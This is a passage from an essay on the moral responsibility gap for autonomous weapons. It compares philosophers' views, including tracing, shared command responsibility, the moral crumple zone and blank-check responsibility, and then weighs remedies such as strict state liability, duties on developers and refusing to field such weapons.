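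If a pilot over the road would have noticed the mattresses, the machine did contribute to the gap, because the army sent it in place of the one person who could have known. Under the principle philosophers call *tracing*, a drunk driver can't escape blame by saying she was too drunk to see the cyclist, because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the commander couldn't predict these villagers, but she knew the aircraft would overlook almost any change in who was using the trucks. Tracing fails if a pilot would have seen nothing unusual either, because choosing a machine then made no difference.

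People higher up may know more than the commander of a single mission. If an unforeseen change leads to a wrong attack in one mission out of 200, an army that flies 1,000 missions can expect about five wrong attacks, though it can't predict which missions they will occur in. Whoever decides on all 1,000 knows roughly how many attacks will go wrong and can choose to fly fewer missions, so that person has both knowledge and control. Matthias dismisses such statistics as useless for assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. That objection is right about a commander who orders one flight, but not about someone who decides on all 1,000.

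Nobody could sensibly put the convoy aircraft on trial, but The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that it could never be appropriate to punish more sophisticated robots. Sparrow has a good answer. He argues that a machine capable of real suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

The rule against using such weapons depends heavily on the word "typically", because Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes this normal. One death on one road, even if nobody is to blame for it, doesn't show that a weapon is of this kind. In the Patriot shootdowns and the attack on the school in Minab, someone could have known more than they did, or could have organised the work better. But those cases involved few fully autonomous decisions, so they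 don't show that the same will be true of future weapons.

### Tools, shared responsibility and accepted risk

Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that even sophisticated autonomous weapons are tools, and that the people who give them tasks are responsible. He also thinks Sparrow's idea of autonomy is too demanding. If acting autonomously means pursuing only one's own ends, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Soldiers and their commanders therefore share responsibility.

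Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. The army had waived its rules on criminal records to let him enlist. During a screening for combat stress, he wrote four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had told a chaplain and his battalion commander something similar. His leaders kept him in service. He and other soldiers then raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and younger sister.

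Green was to blame for his crimes, but Schieman argues that his leaders were also to blame for giving armed duties to someone who plainly couldn't kill with discrimination. A commander who uses a weapon after testers have found it unfit is similarly to blame. This comparison is convincing when someone had a warning, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame when nobody could have known about the problem.

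Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also places responsibility within the military chain of command. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. He thinks it is incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If its decisions aren't genuine, then in his view the people who jointly made and deployed it are responsible.

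Dividing responsibility among many people can also leave each of them with very little. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, describes an error passing down a chain in which software misidentifies an object, an analyst overestimates its military value, a planner assigns a weapon and an officer approves the attack. If none of them could have detected the error, the officer doesn't become responsible just because she acted last. Holland Michel's term "accountability surface" means the degree to which an organisation holds people accountable in practice. He expects automation to shrink it, and warns that involving more people can make it harder to work out who is responsible.

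Another reply is that knowingly taking the risk is itself the fault. Benedikt Bussmann, an ethicist who joined the arms maker Rheinmetall in October 2026, takes roughly this view in trend's interview *KI im Krieg*. He holds responsible those who sent out a system knowing that they couldn't fully control it. This view suits his employer, which makes weapons for others to use, although he also wants developers and everyone else involved to work out their own responsibilities.

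But taking a risk isn't always wrong. If the commander had good reason to think the risk was small, and every other way of closing the road would have endangered more civilians, she did nothing wrong at 06:00. If the risk was unreasonable, she was at fault whether or not anyone died. So an army that accepts this reply should also discipline a commander whose reckless mission happened to harm nobody. Armies seldom look for such cases, because there is no harm to investigate.

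### Accidents without autonomous machines

Some harms are nobody's fault, even when a person is steering the machine. Matthias describes a technician on Earth controlling a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and a sandstorm blocks the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. War causes many such accidents, as when a shell hits a cellar where a family has just taken shelter.

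As Heller argues, honest mistakes by human soldiers already go unpunished too. Whether machines would make matters worse depends partly on what one counts. The figures here are invented:

| | Soldiers | Machines on the same missions |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians wrongly killed | 100 | 40 |
| Deaths for which someone answers | 30 | 5 |
| Deaths for which nobody answers | 70 | 35 |
| Share for which nobody answers | 70% | 87.5% |

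Heller could point out that the machines halve the number of deaths for which nobody answers. Sparrow's rule concerns what a weapon typically does, so the rise in the share of deaths for which nobody answers would count against the machines. Even so, most people would probably prefer 40 deaths to 100. But Holland Michel makes the fair point that an army can become better at avoiding harm while becoming worse at answering for the harm that remains. He also calls existing military accountability "deeply imperfect" and concludes that governments should raise the standard for everyone who uses force. That would be better than accepting the same weak accountability for machines as for soldiers.

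The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option is seriously wrong, such as deciding which of two villages to leave undefended. Making such a choice can haunt people, and others may blame them unfairly, so handing it to a machine could spare them. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Hawaii, is closer to the traditional view. It accepts that every option open to leaders may do harm that stays on their conscience, and argues for preserving leaders' responsible judgement.

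Danaher's argument hardly applies to the convoy, because nobody knew the family was in the truck and so nobody faced a tragic choice about them. A commander who welcomed the responsibility gap would also have less reason to find out who was on the road.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her 2019 definition, in which the human in a complex automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. This can be accidental or intentional.

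Holland Michel cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Some people blamed the pilots for not responding correctly, although Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. American prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

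The supervisor of the convoy aircraft could easily end up in the same position. Requiring her to approve each attack doesn't remove the problem. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who relies on a computer to interpret her radar may fire because of information she can't check.

### Whether one commander should answer for everything

An army could try to prevent a responsibility gap by having someone of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to answer for what the machines do, even without having caused the particular harm. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* makes a related proposal for AI that advises governments on whether to go to war. A person or an oversight body would take responsibility for decisions the AI has influenced.

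Whether this works depends on what kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's gap into four:

- Culpability means deserving blame.
- Moral accountability means being able to explain one's actions to others.
- Public accountability means that officials answer to the public.
- Active responsibility means taking care beforehand that things go well.

A named commander can provide everything on this list except culpability. She knows before the mission that she must ask hard questions, and afterwards she has to explain to the relatives and the public what happened. But signing a form can't make her guilty, any more than a mother becomes a thief by offering to go to prison for her son. If she did everything she reasonably could, it would be unjust to punish her for something nobody could have known, though her superiors can fairly punish her for failing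 to check the tests if she had promised to.

Naming a commander creates a moral crumple zone if she has no real power. A colonel whose superiors order her to sign for an aircraft that she can't test, refuse or recall is there only to take the blame. It is much fairer to hold responsible a general who can delay the purchase, demand further tests and ground the fleet. Ramos's case also differs from a signature in advance, because he took responsibility for an order that he himself had given.

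A general's signature accepting responsibility may mean little in a real army. According to a summary on the website of Adam Mickiewicz University, a 2023 article argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how armies actually assign responsibility and to commanders' incentives. A general who helps to choose the investigators can accept responsibility with little risk to herself. DKI APCSS makes a similar distinction between traceability and accountability. A log can trace an attack to the general without making her answer to anyone outside her control.

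### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the relatives get | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person for each delegation | An explanation from someone, but no money | Harder questions before a mission | An army can name someone with little power |
| Strict liability of states, with compensation | Money, without having to prove fault | Finding out who is on the road | Payments may become a routine expense |
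| Duties on developers | Money only if they can sue | Better testing and honest manuals | A warning in the manual can shift responsibility to the buyer |
| Refusing to field the weapon | Nothing for past deaths, but protection from this weapon | Designing weapons that people can supervise | The army may use something less accurate instead |

*Strict liability* means having to pay for a harm without being at fault. Crootof first proposed *war torts* in 2016 for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. Only her later version, which also covers lawful attacks, would help this family's relatives.

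Strict liability also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. If the state pays only when its officers knew or should have known about civilians, it may save money by looking less carefully. Under strict liability it pays either way, so it has a reason to send a scout to check for civilians.

How much reason compensation gives an army to prevent wrongful deaths depends on the amount. If an army wrongly kills one family in every 500 missions and pays $5,000 per family, the sum Germany paid after the 2009 tanker attack, its expected compensation is $10 per mission. A scout who halves the risk would then save the army only $5 per mission, compared with $4,000 if it had to pay $4 million per family. The money would also have to come from the armed forces' own budget, since a general has little reason to economise on payments that the treasury makes. Even if the payment were large, the relatives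 wouldn't learn from it who made the decision, and an army that has to pay for each death has a reason not to record it.

Duties on developers could bind the people who best understand a weapon's limits. Such duties would do little for the family in the truck, because the aircraft worked as designed. Sparrow thinks that once a weapon's makers have clearly disclosed a limitation, responsibility passes to those who use it. A law on developers should therefore also require the buyer to act on the warning. Otherwise, developers may write long manuals without making many weapons safer.

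Developers also have reasons not to set limits themselves. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied models to the US government but forbade their use in lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Payne's *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support 'Clear Boundaries'*, the Department of War ended its contract and labelled the company a national security risk. A federal appeals court upheld this in September 2026. A group of theologians then supported the company's request for a rehearing, partly because they think autonomous weapons shift responsibility from people to machines. Other developers may conclude that they could lose a major customer by refusing a use. One can also reasonably argue that officials, who answer to voters, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses.

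Refusing to field weapons that nobody can answer for prevents the responsibility gap, but it is the hardest remedy to maintain. Sparrow himself predicts that once one state has weapons that work without human oversight, others will have a powerful incentive to follow. Adevărul's *Când algoritmul decide cine moare* adds that states worry about accepting a limit while an adversary secretly ignores it. Most states have shown that refusal is possible by giving up anti-personnel mines, which Sparrow also criticises because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. However, several of Russia's neighbours began to leave the mine treaty in 2025.

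These remedies can work together. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, combines named roles with audits that use undisclosed tests, stricter thresholds for riskier uses and a common NATO standard. He reviews eight cases between 1988 and 2025, asks which measure might have prevented each failure, and concludes that no single safeguard is enough. Such a review can show that a measure is relevant, but not that it would have worked, because it is easy to design a safeguard for a failure one already understands.

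For the convoy, it would probably be best to require a senior officer to explain the attack to the relatives and the state to compensate them. Neither requirement means pretending that she was guilty. If no senior officer with real power over the aircraft will accept the duty to explain its attacks, the army shouldn't use it.

### Whether responsible weapons mean less violence

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks this search for remedies has become a distraction. She had already argued in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics has taken "a leave of absence" from AI-driven warfare. In her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she observes that years of work on the responsibility gap have not resolved it. Researchers and governments have concentrated instead on building "responsible" systems that comply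 with the law. Schwarz considers that work important, but an attack can be lawful and still wrong. She fears that the phrase "responsible AI" will make ethics meaningless.

Schwarz sees responsibility as a relationship in which people answer to others, including those they harm, and treat them as human beings rather than data. She would rather ask whether current policies are leading towards a more violent future than ask what would make a weapon legally compliant.

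A safer weapon could lead to more deaths if armies use it more often. For example, if 2% of an army's missions kill civilians by mistake, 100 missions would include two such errors. If a better aircraft cuts the rate to 0.5% but the army then flies 1,000 missions, there would be five. Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons have this effect, but the US strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war against Iran show how fast an army can now attack.

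Heller defends autonomous weapons against most criticism, but he is most persuaded by a similar objection, which is that democratic states may go to war more readily if machines reduce their casualties. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so he sees this as an objection to modern warfare in general. That doesn't answer the objection, because making states even more willing to go to war can still do harm.

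Schwarz's question is less useful to the commander who has to decide at 06:00 whether to send this aircraft over this road, because she can't change how often her country goes to war. She still needs limits, a supervisor and a working radio link. Governments and parliaments are better placed to consider the question, and should do so before they buy ten times as many aircraft because each one is safer.
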